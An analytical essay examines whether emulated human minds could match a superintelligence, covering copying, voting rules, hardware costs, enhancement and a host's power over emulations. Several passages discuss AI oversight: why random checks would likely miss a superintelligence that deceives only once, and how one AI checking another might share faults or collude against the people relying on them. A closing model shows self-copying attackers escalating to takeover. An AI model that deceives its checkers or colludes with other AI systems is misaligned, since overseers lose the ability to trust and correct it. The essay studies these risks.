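On longer tasks, copies would have to explain things to one another. Suppose 1,000 copies each spend a year on a different subject and then give one another an hour's briefing. Each would spend 999 hours listening, or about 125 eight-hour days, and would still know only an hour's worth of each of the other subjects. The copies would also miss some discoveries. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist whose fields share a pattern that only someone with deep knowledge of both could notice, so neither would know which part of their knowledge to explain. An AI that could merge its copies would have all 1,000 years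 of study in one mind.

### Whom the copies would represent

A few people copied many times could become powerful without humanity reaching parity with a superintelligence. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a single uploaded brain could be copied into a vast population of very fast thinkers, and that the rest of humanity probably could not keep up.

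Hanson expects most emulated people, or "ems", to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, about one in eight million of the people now alive. Biological humans would live at the margins on income from their investments. Scientific American calls this too optimistic, because the ems should be able to take that income too. If these thousand groups of copies did match a superintelligence, everyone else might face two stronger parties, the ems and the superintelligence, instead of one. Ems would keep ordinary human motives, including selfish ones, and employers would be choosing them for productivity rather than concern for others.

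If every copy of an emulated person had a vote, whoever could afford the most hardware could win any election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. Either would be hard to enforce because whoever runs the hardware might copy people in secret or without their consent.

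One way to stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves is to give each original human a single vote for all their copies to share, a rule sometimes summed up as "one upload, one vote". Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a similar rule, in which people who duplicate themselves have to share their voting power with the copies. If someone made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. The rule becomes harder to defend as the copies grow apart, because after 30 years of separate life they would be different people and each would still have almost no say. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. They think restrictions on copies can still be acceptable if people would accept the same restrictions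 on humans who could duplicate themselves at will.

Contributors to *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion of democracy among ems, considered other rules. One was to deny new copies the vote until they had diverged from the original, much as children wait 18 years. A critic replied that people could design copies who never diverge. The length of the wait would also be hard to set. At a speedup of 1,000, 18 years of experience pass in less than a week, while 18 calendar years would feel like 18,000. Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed might work, though they would require intrusive monitoring. But faster thinking costs money, so the rich would have more votes.

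Another contributor suggested building a representative from memories that every citizen donates. Copies would have few new memories to offer, so copying would add almost no influence. But the idea depends on merging memories from different people, which should be harder than merging memories from copies.

Biological humans might do better to use copies as delegates than to treat them as extra citizens. Voters could choose one person, examine them thoroughly and approve a saved version. The delegation could then run as many copies as a negotiation needed, and regularly restore them to the saved version so that their values stayed as approved. But a delegate restored every night would have to rely on notes for everything learned the day before, while the superintelligence it was negotiating with could remember all of it.

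## Could emulated people hold their own against AI that runs on the same hardware?

A delegation of emulated people would run on computers that could run AI instead. Even if a superintelligence thought no better than the delegates, it might do far more thinking on each chip.

### What an hour of thought would cost

The LessWrong memo that estimated the hardware for one emulated person puts the cost of running that person at about $40,000 an hour, assuming 20,000 H100s rented at $2 per chip per hour. The memo predicts that the person would think one to five times as fast as a biological human, so each hour the person experiences would cost $8,000 to $40,000.

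Those figures assume that developers delete many of the person's weaker synapses. An emulated person with all their synapses would need about 44,000 H100s and would think 1.2 to 3.6 times as fast as a biological human, which raises the price to between $24,000 and $73,000 per hour of thought. The memo uses its own lower figures to make three comparisons.

| Compared with | Emulated person | Alternative | Ratio |
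|---|---|---|---|
| A senior professional | $8,000–$40,000 per hour of thought | $200 per hour | 40–200 |
| An AI model writing a 2,000-word document | Several hours at $40,000 | A few cents | About a million |
| Copies of an AI model on the same 20,000 chips | One person | 1,250–2,500 copies | 1,250–2,500 |

The comparison with a professional is the fairest because both people do the same kind of thinking, but it doesn't involve AI. The author connects it to AI by arguing that AI could transform the economy only if its work cost little more than human work. On that assumption, emulated people would cost roughly 40 to 200 times as much as AI, or more if AI were cheaper than human labour.

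The comparison with the document is the least fair. The few cents cover only the 3,000 or so tokens (word fragments) that the AI writes, not what it reads or its failed attempts. The two documents might also differ in quality. But even if the AI needed a thousand times as many tokens to do the job well, it would cost $30 to $90, and three hours of the emulated person's time would cost over a thousand times as much.

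One way to compare the two sides is to count how many copies of each the same chips could run, with 8 to 16 H100s for each copy of the AI model. But a copy of a model is not equivalent to a person. One copy can work on many requests at once, so the count may understate what AI can do. A copy may also be worse than a person at some kinds of work, and future models may be bigger. If each copy needed 100 chips, the same hardware would run only 200 copies.

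Emulated people would be competing with AI that is already very capable. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability, beating the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In August, 6 per cent of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

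Bogaart and colleagues also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The same $1,000 would buy 50 to 150 seconds of an emulated person's thought, and no human expert could build such an attack in under three minutes. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, and results on one task are weak evidence about others.

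### How many emulated people the world's chips could run

The memo relies on a forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the latest published count, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were probably running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI expected total sales to roughly triple in 2026, as they did in 2025, to about 60 million.

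| Supply of AI chips | H100-equivalents | People at 20,000 each | At 40,000 each | At 70,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2025 | 16 million | 800 | 400 | 230 |
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 1,000 | 500 | 290 |
| End of 2026, if the total triples | 60 million | 3,000 | 1,500 | 860 |
| End of 2028, as projected | 200 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,900 |

The last row uses an August 2026 projection by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. It may be too low, because they start from 20 million chips, which matches Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025.

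The table assumes that every AI chip in the world runs only emulations. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had shut down ChatGPT and stopped all its research, those chips could have run about 40 emulated people. Five other companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at that time, according to Epoch AI, so a few firms would decide whether anyone ran emulations on the scale the table assumes.

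These numbers are approximate, partly because H100-equivalents are a better unit for AI than for emulation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by an H100's, but the number of emulated people a chip can support depends mainly on its memory. Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips are also uncertain, with the high end typically about twice the low end.

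### How much computing equality would take

Suppose that emulated people need r times as much hardware as AI to do the same amount of thinking. Give them a share s of the world's computing and leave the rest to AI. The two sides do equal amounts of thinking when

s/r = 1 − s, which gives s = r/(1 + r).

If AI does 1,000 times as much thinking as emulated people on the same amount of hardware, emulated people need 99.9 per cent of all computing power to match it. If AI does only 10 times as much, they still need 91 per cent.

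This calculation assumes that AI uses all its chips to think, although companies also use many to train new models. If AI used half its chips for thinking, the share of chips that emulated people need would fall only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent.

More importantly, the formula treats every hour of thought as equally useful. Amdahl's law applies to AI too, so on tasks that it can't fully divide, a rival with a thousand times the labour gains much less than the formula implies. But if the superintelligence thinks better than people do, people would still be behind with an equal amount of thought.

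The formula also leaves out the more than eight billion biological humans, who think without using any chips. A few hundred emulated people would add almost nothing to the total amount of human thought, so they would have to contribute something biological humans can't, such as speed, identical copies or the possibility of later improvement.

Emulated people could also use AI tools, as biological people do. This would greatly increase their output, but they would then depend on the tools' honesty. That dependence matters most when the tools come from the superintelligence they are trying to match.

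### Whether emulated people could become much cheaper

The most hopeful figure is Carlsmith's estimate of about 10^15 operations a second. Fifteen H100s can do that many ordinary operations. If each emulated person needed only fifteen chips, the chips running at the end of 2025 could support about a million emulated people, at around $30 an hour each. An emulated person would then need about as much hardware as a copy of an AI model, and r could be close to 1.

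But Carlsmith estimated how much computing it takes to do what a brain does by any method that works, and AI developers could use the same method. His figure also covers only arithmetic, while the main limit on an emulation is memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, or about one bit for every 18 synapses, compared with 32 bytes for each synapse that can learn. To fit, the person would have to be stored in a form quite unlike a list of synapses.

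Even a simplified emulation would need far more hardware than an AI model if it still modeled synapses. Storing numbers less precisely and deleting most of the synapses might reduce the hardware needed for one emulation to 12,500 H100s, which could still run about 800 to 1,600 copies of an AI model.

A bigger reduction would probably require distillation, which replaces the brain model with a compact neural network. Developers would run the full emulation, record its responses in many situations, and train the small network to match them. If the brain divides neatly into regions, the signals between regions would provide a huge amount of training data. Using only what the person said and did would provide far less, about 26 megabytes per year of waking life at about 10 bits of choices per second. Running the full emulation for that year would cost between $200 million and $640 million.

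Distillation might also fail to preserve the person. A distilled network could still count as an emulation if it reproduced, for instance, how each brain region's state changes and affects the others. Training only on someone's outputs does not guarantee this, because many different inner workings could produce the right responses in the situations developers recorded.

Suppose a woman has a strong loyalty that rarely affects what she says. A distilled version of her might lack it and pass every test of ordinary conversation. The loss would matter when a superintelligence offered the distilled version something in exchange for abandoning the people she represented. Her colleagues could look for such faults by putting the full emulation through the same situation, but they would have to think of the situation first and spend the computing power to run the full emulation.

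A network copy of a person would also need to change over time as the original would have. It could match the original perfectly on the first day but learn differently from experience, so that a year later it held different beliefs. Training it to change correctly would mean making an emulated person live through years of experience, which the memo's author sees as a possible moral problem.

Competition could eliminate emulated people even without distillation. In the forum discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, the opening contributor argued that an employer who controlled emulations would alter them to get more work done, and would prefer workers to whom it had no moral obligations. After enough changes they would no longer be emulated people, so an economy of emulations might barely exist before more efficient systems replaced it. The contributor also expected experiments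 on emulations to be very cheap, which they would not be at tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The argument is persuasive for ordinary labour but weaker for delegates, because the people who appoint them want a particular human's judgement and would defeat their own purpose by replacing it.

Even good distillation would probably leave AI with an advantage, because AI developers could use any method that compresses a person and wouldn't have to preserve anybody. According to the memo, evolution also built the brain under severe physical limits, and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy would inherit these inefficiencies. Even if r fell to 2, emulated people would need two-thirds of all computing to match AI.

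Cheaper hardware would allow more emulated people to exist, but it would reduce r only if it helped emulation more than AI. Recent chips seem to have helped AI more. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the chips sold by mid-2025 with those sold by mid-2026. Their combined capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak rate of 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, on Epoch AI's index, Nvidia's GB300 can run eight times as much of this work as the H200, an improved version of the H100. The GB300's 288 gigabytes of memory would hold only 3.6 times as many synapses as an H100's. The index measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with one model the GB300 achieved about half of it.

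AI software is improving too. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. AI developers can adopt any better algorithm they find, but an emulation has to keep computing whatever the original brain computed.

Chips designed for emulation could narrow the gap. Much of an H100's speed comes from circuits that an emulation can't use, so comparing the two on AI chips understates how well emulation could perform. Hardware with far more memory beside each processor might reduce r considerably. But someone would first have to pay to develop it, while AI companies already have customers paying for their hardware.

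### Whether parity requires equal output

People might not need to do as much thinking as a superintelligence to check its work or refuse its proposals. Suppose that emulated people do only a fraction k as much thinking as AI. The share of computing they need is then

s = kr/(1 + kr).

| Thinking done by emulated people, relative to AI | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
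| One hundredth | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| One thousandth | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as much thought as producing it, and emulated people check a random one in every hundred pieces of the AI's work, they would do a thousandth as much thinking as the AI. But if an emulation needs 1,000 times as much computing as the AI to do the same amount of thinking, this checking would still take half of the world's computing.

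Random checks are good at catching faults that occur often. If 300 pieces of work contain a serious fault, checking a random 1 per cent of all work gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the superintelligence deceives people only once, the same checks have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Checkers would do better to concentrate on the few decisions that could do irreversible harm, if they could identify them.

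Using emulated people as checkers would also be expensive. An hour of an emulated person's thought would cost as much as hiring a biological professional for 120 to 370 hours. Ordinary software can verify formal mathematical proofs without human judgement. Emulated people would be worth the money mainly for urgent work that needs human judgement, and at one to four times human speed they would save little time. The memo's author therefore prefers biological humans with AI tools.

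The author also doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can see more of what happens inside an AI model and will have tested it much more thoroughly, while a faulty emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". This is a good reason not to put the first emulated people in charge of anything. It is less convincing when an AI is used to check another AI from the same company or trained on the same data, because the two could share a fault that a human would not have, or cooperate against the people relying on them.

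Refusing a proposal takes far less thought than checking it. One person can withhold a signature or a key without understanding the proposal, and a biological person can do it without using any chips. But people who refuse everything they can't check avoid the dangers and also lose the benefits. If a superintelligence offered a vaccine during a pandemic and nobody could verify it in time, refusing it might lead to many deaths.

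An emulated delegate who refuses runs a further risk. If the chips that run one emulated person could instead run AI that does the thinking of a thousand such people, a host who wanted more AI would have a reason to take those chips back. Repeated refusals would give the host another reason.

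## Could an emulated person become more intelligent, as well as faster?

Faster hardware and more copies would give emulated people more hours of thought, but they would think no better than the original person. If a superintelligence can have thoughts that no human can, the extra hours may not help much.

### Whether time can make up for ability

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs very fast. He thought such a mind could be dangerous. If masters who thought a million times more slowly than he did confined him to his house, he had little doubt that within a few years of his own time he could give them "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. But he thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a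 dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of experience, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Whether more time would bring the dog the insight depends on whether it has a small chance of the insight or none. A mind with one chance in a thousand of finding an idea in any year has a 63 per cent chance of finding it in a thousand years (1 − 0.999^1000). If the yearly chance is zero, more time does not help. Even with a small yearly chance, emulated people on today's chips could gain little, because at the 1.2 to 3.6 times human speed that those chips might allow, a thousand years of thought would take between 280 and 830 calendar years.

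Dogs may be a poor comparison, though. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, thinks that speed and memory are the only limits on what a human mind can grasp, and that people can extend both. He argues in Patel's interview *David Deutsch* that a brain can in principle run any program, so a person with better hardware could compute whatever a superintelligence computes. If some concept needed a special piece of brain, that piece would be another computer, and engineers could add an artificial version that sent the same signals. When the astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee, Deutsch replied that computers can make up for a shortage of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries (quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*).

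Patel objected that animals seem to have a limited form of the same ability. A cat may work out that it can open a door by jumping onto the handle from a countertop, without having seen anyone do it. Deutsch thinks the cat's genes give it a very sophisticated program for moving around in unfamiliar places, unrelated to creating explanations. Cats cannot tell stories. If he is right, a dog's mind lacks something human minds have, and running it faster would not add it.

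The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far*. Computers above a certain threshold can all simulate one another, differing only in speed, so he doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He thinks we could follow what they did by replaying it in extreme slow motion.

This argument shows that a person could carry out a superintelligence's calculations, but not that the person would understand them. A clerk doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to get through one second of a program running at 10^15 operations a second, and might still not know what the program had been doing. In *Re: Genius dogs*, part of a 1997 mailing-list exchange about a computer operated by dogs, Bostrom accepted that only the whole system could be superintelligent, not any of the dogs.

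Some differences between people are also hard to explain by thinking time alone. In the same exchange, Hal Finney argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity, however long they thought about it. He suggested giving average people unlimited time on hard intelligence-test problems, which would be a cheap way to learn something about the value of speed. Patel raised the point with Deutsch, citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributed this to culture and motivation. Patel then pointed out that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, and Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait nobody had measured. That explanation seems strained, but the twin evidence concerns how people differ within one lifetime, so it does not show that a slower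 thinker would never reach the same ideas given enough time.

A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes the stronger objection that no human has infinite memory and nobody can wipe a brain and reload it. Limited memory then limits which ideas a person can hold at all, and extra hardware alone would not remove that limit.

Matching a superintelligence requires less than being able to discover its ideas, because people could understand it by following ideas they would never have had. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates ideas that humans were unlikely to think of but can understand from thinking organised around distinctions unavailable to humans. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people could understand everything a neural network does, given enough time,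 memory aids and good explanations. Thinking faster would help people a great deal with ideas they can follow, but it would not help at all with ideas they cannot represent. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's ideas would be of each kind.

### What engineers might change

Chalmers points out that emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Developers who build an AI by machine learning can probably improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, but an accurate emulation has nothing comparable to improve. Engineers would have to alter the brain model to make the emulation more intelligent than a human.

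They might start by adding cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, according to Patel, so it accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between people, and the correlation does not prove causation. Brains often keep working after losing tissue, but *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* notes that there is no precedent for adding it. A surgeon would have to weave in new fibres among the long, tangled ones that connect distant regions. An engineer could add the connections to an emulation by editing data, but would have to know which ones to add. An adult brain might learn to use the new area, but this is conjecture. Since the cortex holds nearly all the synapses in the estimate used earlier, doubling it would raise the hardware for one person from about 44,000 H100s to about 86,000.

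Working memory, the ability to keep a handful of items in mind at once, seems a more direct target. People already get around its limits by writing things down, and an emulated person could have notes appear instantly. Enlarging it is harder, because neuroscientists link working memory to activity in several brain regions and have found no single store to expand.

Engineers could also alter plasticity. Synapses that changed more readily might let a person learn faster, or restore the ability to learn that Hanson feared very old emulated people would lose, though they might also overwrite old memories. Small molecular changes matter here, since altering a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. But most of the evidence, including from drugs and lost sleep, concerns changes that make learning worse or merely different.

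A related change would alter motivation. The forum thread suggests that engineers could change what a person finds pleasant or painful by setting the number of receptors on each cell. Someone who came to love checking proofs might get much more done without being more intelligent. But changing what a person enjoys comes close to changing what they value.

The last possibility is a direct link to software and AI models. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence with computers would be an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building AI from nothing, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to build. A fast link would help an emulated person calculate and look things up. The forum thread suggests judging the person and the linked software as one system if the link is fast enough.

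For parity, it matters which part of that system does the thinking. If a delegate asks a linked AI model whether a treaty clause is safe, and "yes" arrives in her mind as if it were her own conclusion, the ability is still the model's. She is no better able to check the answer than a biological person reading it on a screen, and she may be worse off if she cannot tell the model's conclusions from her own. The same problem arises in Bostrom's 1997 message. Bostrom thought a person sped up a million-fold would count as a superintelligence if somebody had taught them a universal algorithm for intelligence, but the person would be running the algorithm much as the dogs ran their computer.

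### Changing a copy and testing it

Unlike surgeons, engineers working on an emulation could save a person's state, change one thing in a copy, test the copy, and then keep the change or return to the saved version. They would not need to know in advance why a change would work. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, compares the brain to badly organised "spaghetti code" that nobody designed to be improved. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and she argues that people could do the same with biological changes and different educations, then copy whatever worked.

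How far this could go depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier to find. Chalmers considers both possibilities. If every round made the person 10 per cent more intelligent, 49 rounds would multiply their intelligence more than a hundredfold. If the gains halved each time, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the total would be

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

and the person would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond where they started. Nobody has a scale on which such percentages have a precise meaning, but the contrast between the two cases does not depend on one.

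Testing would be slow, because a change in plasticity might show its effects only after months of experience. A round that included a year of experience would take 3.3 to 10 calendar months at the speeds today's chips might allow, and 49 such rounds would take 14 to 41 years. Testing 100 altered copies at once, for a year of experience each, would occupy about 4.4 million H100s and cost $20 billion to $64 billion.

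It would also be much easier to test ability than values. Engineers can score a copy's mathematics in an afternoon, but a copy that has become slightly less loyal or more cruel might answer every question about its values correctly. Choosing the copies with the best scores would do nothing to remove such changes. If each accepted change had a 2 per cent chance of damaging the person's values unnoticed, the chance of at least one such change over 49 rounds would be

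1 − 0.98^49 ≈ 63 per cent.

Engineers could consult earlier versions of the person, as Hanson suggests, but those versions would be judging someone more intelligent than themselves, who might be able to persuade them of almost anything. Increasing the person's intelligence in small steps would help, because each version would have to judge only a slightly more intelligent successor, though small errors could still add up.

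The method is also morally troubling, because many altered copies would probably be confused, distressed or in pain, and returning to the saved version would mean ending them. The original person could consent beforehand, but an altered copy might not agree. *Replication Ethics* (2017) stresses that a working emulation would not necessarily be conscious. Engineers therefore could not know whether a failed experiment had hurt anybody. In a related case, Deutsch guesses that someone could install a human mind in an ape's brain by changing its neurons, but thinks it would be highly immoral to create a person inside deficient hardware.

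### Whether an enhanced person would keep their sanity and values

The 2026 essay warned about partial emulations, but argues that a completely emulated person could raise their own intelligence and then prevent AI from killing everyone, because they would start with human values. Its author accepts that the person might damage those values by accident or be corrupted by power, and would be very powerful and isolated from other people. To the author, the risk still seems worth taking, given how likely they consider extinction by AI.

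The LessWrong memo on emulation, by contrast, argues that making someone much more intelligent could impair them or change their values. Antidepressants and small genetic differences already alter personality and thinking, and this would be a far larger intervention. The memo also predicts that the effects would be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose developers control its design.

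The drug evidence only partly supports this. People who take antidepressants usually remain recognisably themselves. Drugs also act throughout the brain, whereas engineers could change one region of an emulation and undo the change if it went badly. But nobody has evidence about large changes, and being able to undo a change helps only if somebody notices that it has gone wrong.

The memo's other objection is that AI systems are easier to improve than people, so enhanced people could keep pace only if everyone else held back. The memo considers this unlikely without a worldwide halt to AI development. The 14 to 41 years calculated above make this objection hard to answer, unless the hardware becomes far faster or the gains come in a few large steps.

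### Emulation as a platform for building safe AI

Salamon and Shulman propose a use for emulation that does not depend on enhancing anyone. They argue that a world of emulated people would not be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it sooner, and the takeovers and loss of values that Shulman feared could also destabilize that world. Salamon expects the world to end up in one of a few lasting states: totalitarianism, extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled explosion in machine intelligence. She therefore asks whether developing emulation first would improve the odds of a controlled explosion.

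She thinks it probably would. Emulated people would be more familiar than a new kind of AI, so others could prepare safeguards for them in advance. Operators could test a person repeatedly from the same saved state and put them in a carefully limited role, though she accepts that moral objections might prevent this. Speed could also give the leader in an arms race more time for safety work. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give researchers 4,000 years of thought. At the speeds today's chips might allow, it would give them 5 to 14 years, which would still be useful.

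Another advantage is that emulated researchers would speed up as computers did, so the AI programs they were studying would not outgrow them so quickly. The researchers would only partly keep up, because the memory bandwidth that limits an emulated person's speed has grown more slowly than processing speed. If past trends continued, the processing available for AI would still almost double every two years relative to the speed of the researchers' thinking.

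Salamon is least sure whether emulation can come first, because the same research would speed up AI modelled on the brain. She also mentions using a partly controlled AI to create the emulations, which would then help to build a more advanced AI. That order better matches when each technology is likely to arrive, but the first AI would then have created the researchers' own minds.

Even if the plan succeeded, it would produce a machine more intelligent than its builders. They would have better reasons to trust it, but they still couldn't match its intelligence.

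## What power would whoever runs the hardware have over an emulated person?

However fast, numerous or intelligent emulated people became, each would still run on a machine that somebody controlled. That host might be a company, a government, another emulated person or a superintelligence. Any of them would have much the same powers over the emulated person, because those powers come from the way an emulation works, though a superintelligence could use some of them far better than a human firm.

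### What a host could do

The emulation program computes X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)) at every time step, where X is the person's state, I is the input to their senses and F is the rule that updates their brain. The host can interfere with every part of this computation. It can stop the person by not computing the next step, or slow them by leaving a longer gap between steps. The person would feel neither, because the equation doesn't include the length of the gap. They could find out only from an input that revealed the outside time, such as a clock or a message from a friend. At a thousandth of normal speed, a calendar year would pass in less than nine hours of experience. Stopping someone does them no lasting damage as long as somebody keeps X. Deleting them means erasing X from the machine and from every backup.

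Whoever runs the hardware could copy or read an emulated person's stored data without changing it, so the person would have no sign of either. Neuroscientists can't yet read a memory from a map of synapses, but the host could instead start a copy of the person, have someone who seems trustworthy question it, and then delete it.

Whoever runs the hardware could edit an emulated person. Changing the right synapses could add or remove a memory, and changing how neurons respond could make someone calmer, more trusting or unable to learn. A human host would have little idea which synapses to change, but could experiment on copies by trial and error, as engineers might do to raise someone's intelligence.

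The host can also control everything the person sees and hears. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that emulates a human mind called Emma and often tricks her into believing that she has escaped into the real world. The company gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If it dislikes her choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain model and tests her again.

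An emulated delegate would have no hope of bargaining successfully with her own host. Suppose she has been told to accept no less than a certain share of some resource for humans, and to keep that minimum secret. The host copies her and offers the copy 50 per cent. It then deletes that copy, starts another from the same state and offers 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the first answer, and keeps halving the range in this way. Seven trials would find her minimum to within one percentage point. If each trial took an hour of her thought, the search would cost between $170,000 and $510,000 at the prices estimated earlier for H100s. The host would then offer the real delegate just above her minimum, and she might think she had bargained well. The host could find the most persuasive argument in the same way, without knowing any neuroscience.

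### Where the control sits

Different parties might control different parts of the system. A utility could own the power station while one company designs the chips and another runs the software.

| Layer | What someone who controls it could do | What the emulated person could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and buildings | Stop the person, slow them by rationing power, or destroy the machines | A jump in outside clocks after a stop |
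| Chips | Read or change anything in memory, and carry out instructions wrongly | Nothing directly |
| Low-level software, which starts programs and allocates memory | Pause, copy, read, edit or delete the person | A jump in outside clocks after a pause |
| Emulation program | Change how the person's neurons respond and learn | Perhaps a change in mood, memory or ability |
| Virtual world | Choose what the person sees, hears and reads | All of it, including any mistakes |

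Controlling the chips and low-level software gives the most power over an emulated person, because every number in the emulation passes through them. Whoever controls them could in principle change both the emulation program and the virtual world. Someone who controls only the electricity can stop the person but can't read their thoughts, and someone who controls only the virtual world can deceive them but can't edit their mind.

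An emulated person would directly see only the virtual world, and all their evidence about the software and hardware running it would reach them through that world. If they opened a window to inspect their own code, it would show whatever the low-level software sent to it. If they ran a program to test the machine, the same machine would report the result. Agreeing on a password with a friend before the scan wouldn't prove that later messages came from the friend, because the host could get the password from a copy of the emulated person.

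An emulated person would find it hard to notice edits to their mind, because they would have to judge the edits with the edited mind. A diary might show that they used to distrust a proposal they now like, but the host would probably store the diary too and could change it. Friends outside the emulation would have a better chance of noticing, provided the host didn't alter the conversation. The person might also spot a mistake in the virtual world, such as a colleague who has forgotten something he ought to know. The host could then correct the mistake and restore the person to a state from before they noticed it.

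### Vulnerability, ownership and theft

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) pointed out that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulated person's mind, that the person might not control the hardware their survival depends on, and that someone could copy them without their knowledge. He thought it would be ethical to require strict privacy protection and to give emulated people ownership of their hardware, or legal protection over it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". In a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also asked who owns a brain scan and whether an emulated person has a right to run in real time, so that they can deal with the rest of society.

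An emulated person who owned the computer they ran on would still have less control over it than people have over their bodies. A body responds only to its owner's nerves, while anyone with the administrator's password can control a computer, whoever legally owns it. The emulated person could sue an intruder, but only if they knew about the intrusion, and they would not know about the secret copying that Sandberg gives as an example.

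Hanson is more optimistic about security. *Hanson's Predictions*, a commentary by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes *The Age of Em* as saying that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault and disease. Hanson still expects most ems to fear mind-theft, though some would let anyone copy and run them. A thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, learn its secrets, or make the investment in its training worthless.

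Even without theft, most of Hanson's ems would earn barely enough to pay their rent. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an em too old to earn its rent would be erased, voluntarily or not. Shulman's 2008 post *"Evicting" brain emulations*, which MinibearRex (2012) summarised on LessWrong, warned that ems who faced eviction whenever a slightly better model appeared would resent it, and could be very dangerous if they were smarter, faster and more united than biological humans. Emulated people living on a superintelligence's hardware would have the same grievance but much less power to act on it.

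Caplan predicted on Econlib (2016) that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves". He argued that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not either. He also argued that humans would at first choose which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. His argument applies more strongly to copies made for labour than to a public delegate or a rich volunteer, whose friends and supporters would have reasons to protect them.

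A person might also sign away their rights before the scan. JURIST (2021) examines the television series *Upload*, in which a dying man on a hospital gurney accepts a hosting company's terms of service and gives up legal personhood, the right to own property and the ability to make contracts. The company then charges a monthly fee, and the account holder may delete or freeze him. A destructive scan would also tempt real people who were already dying, and they would have little time or power to negotiate.

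### Whether anyone could enforce property in computing time

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the danger is closely tied to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in CPU cycles (time on a computer's processors), but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

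A simple model suggests why stolen computing time would matter more in a world with emulated people. A thief could use it to run copies of a skilled attacker, who could then steal more. Let r be the average number of further copies for which each copy can seize hardware before the owners shut it down. If r is below 1, one attacker leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

copies, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number grows until the hardware runs out. A small improvement in attack methods could therefore turn a nuisance into a takeover.

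On present hardware, r would be close to zero. Running a second copy would take about 44,000 H100s drawing some 31 megawatts, and the owners would notice if that much equipment stopped doing its usual work. Stealing the data would also be slow, since sending a person's 3.5 to 5.4 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take three to five days. These obstacles would shrink as hardware improved, and they would not restrain a host, which already has the data and the machines.

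Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They add, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would be more emulated people at the start. In their view, publishing the technology makes it safer if people can keep the computers secure, but may make things worse if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and free software.

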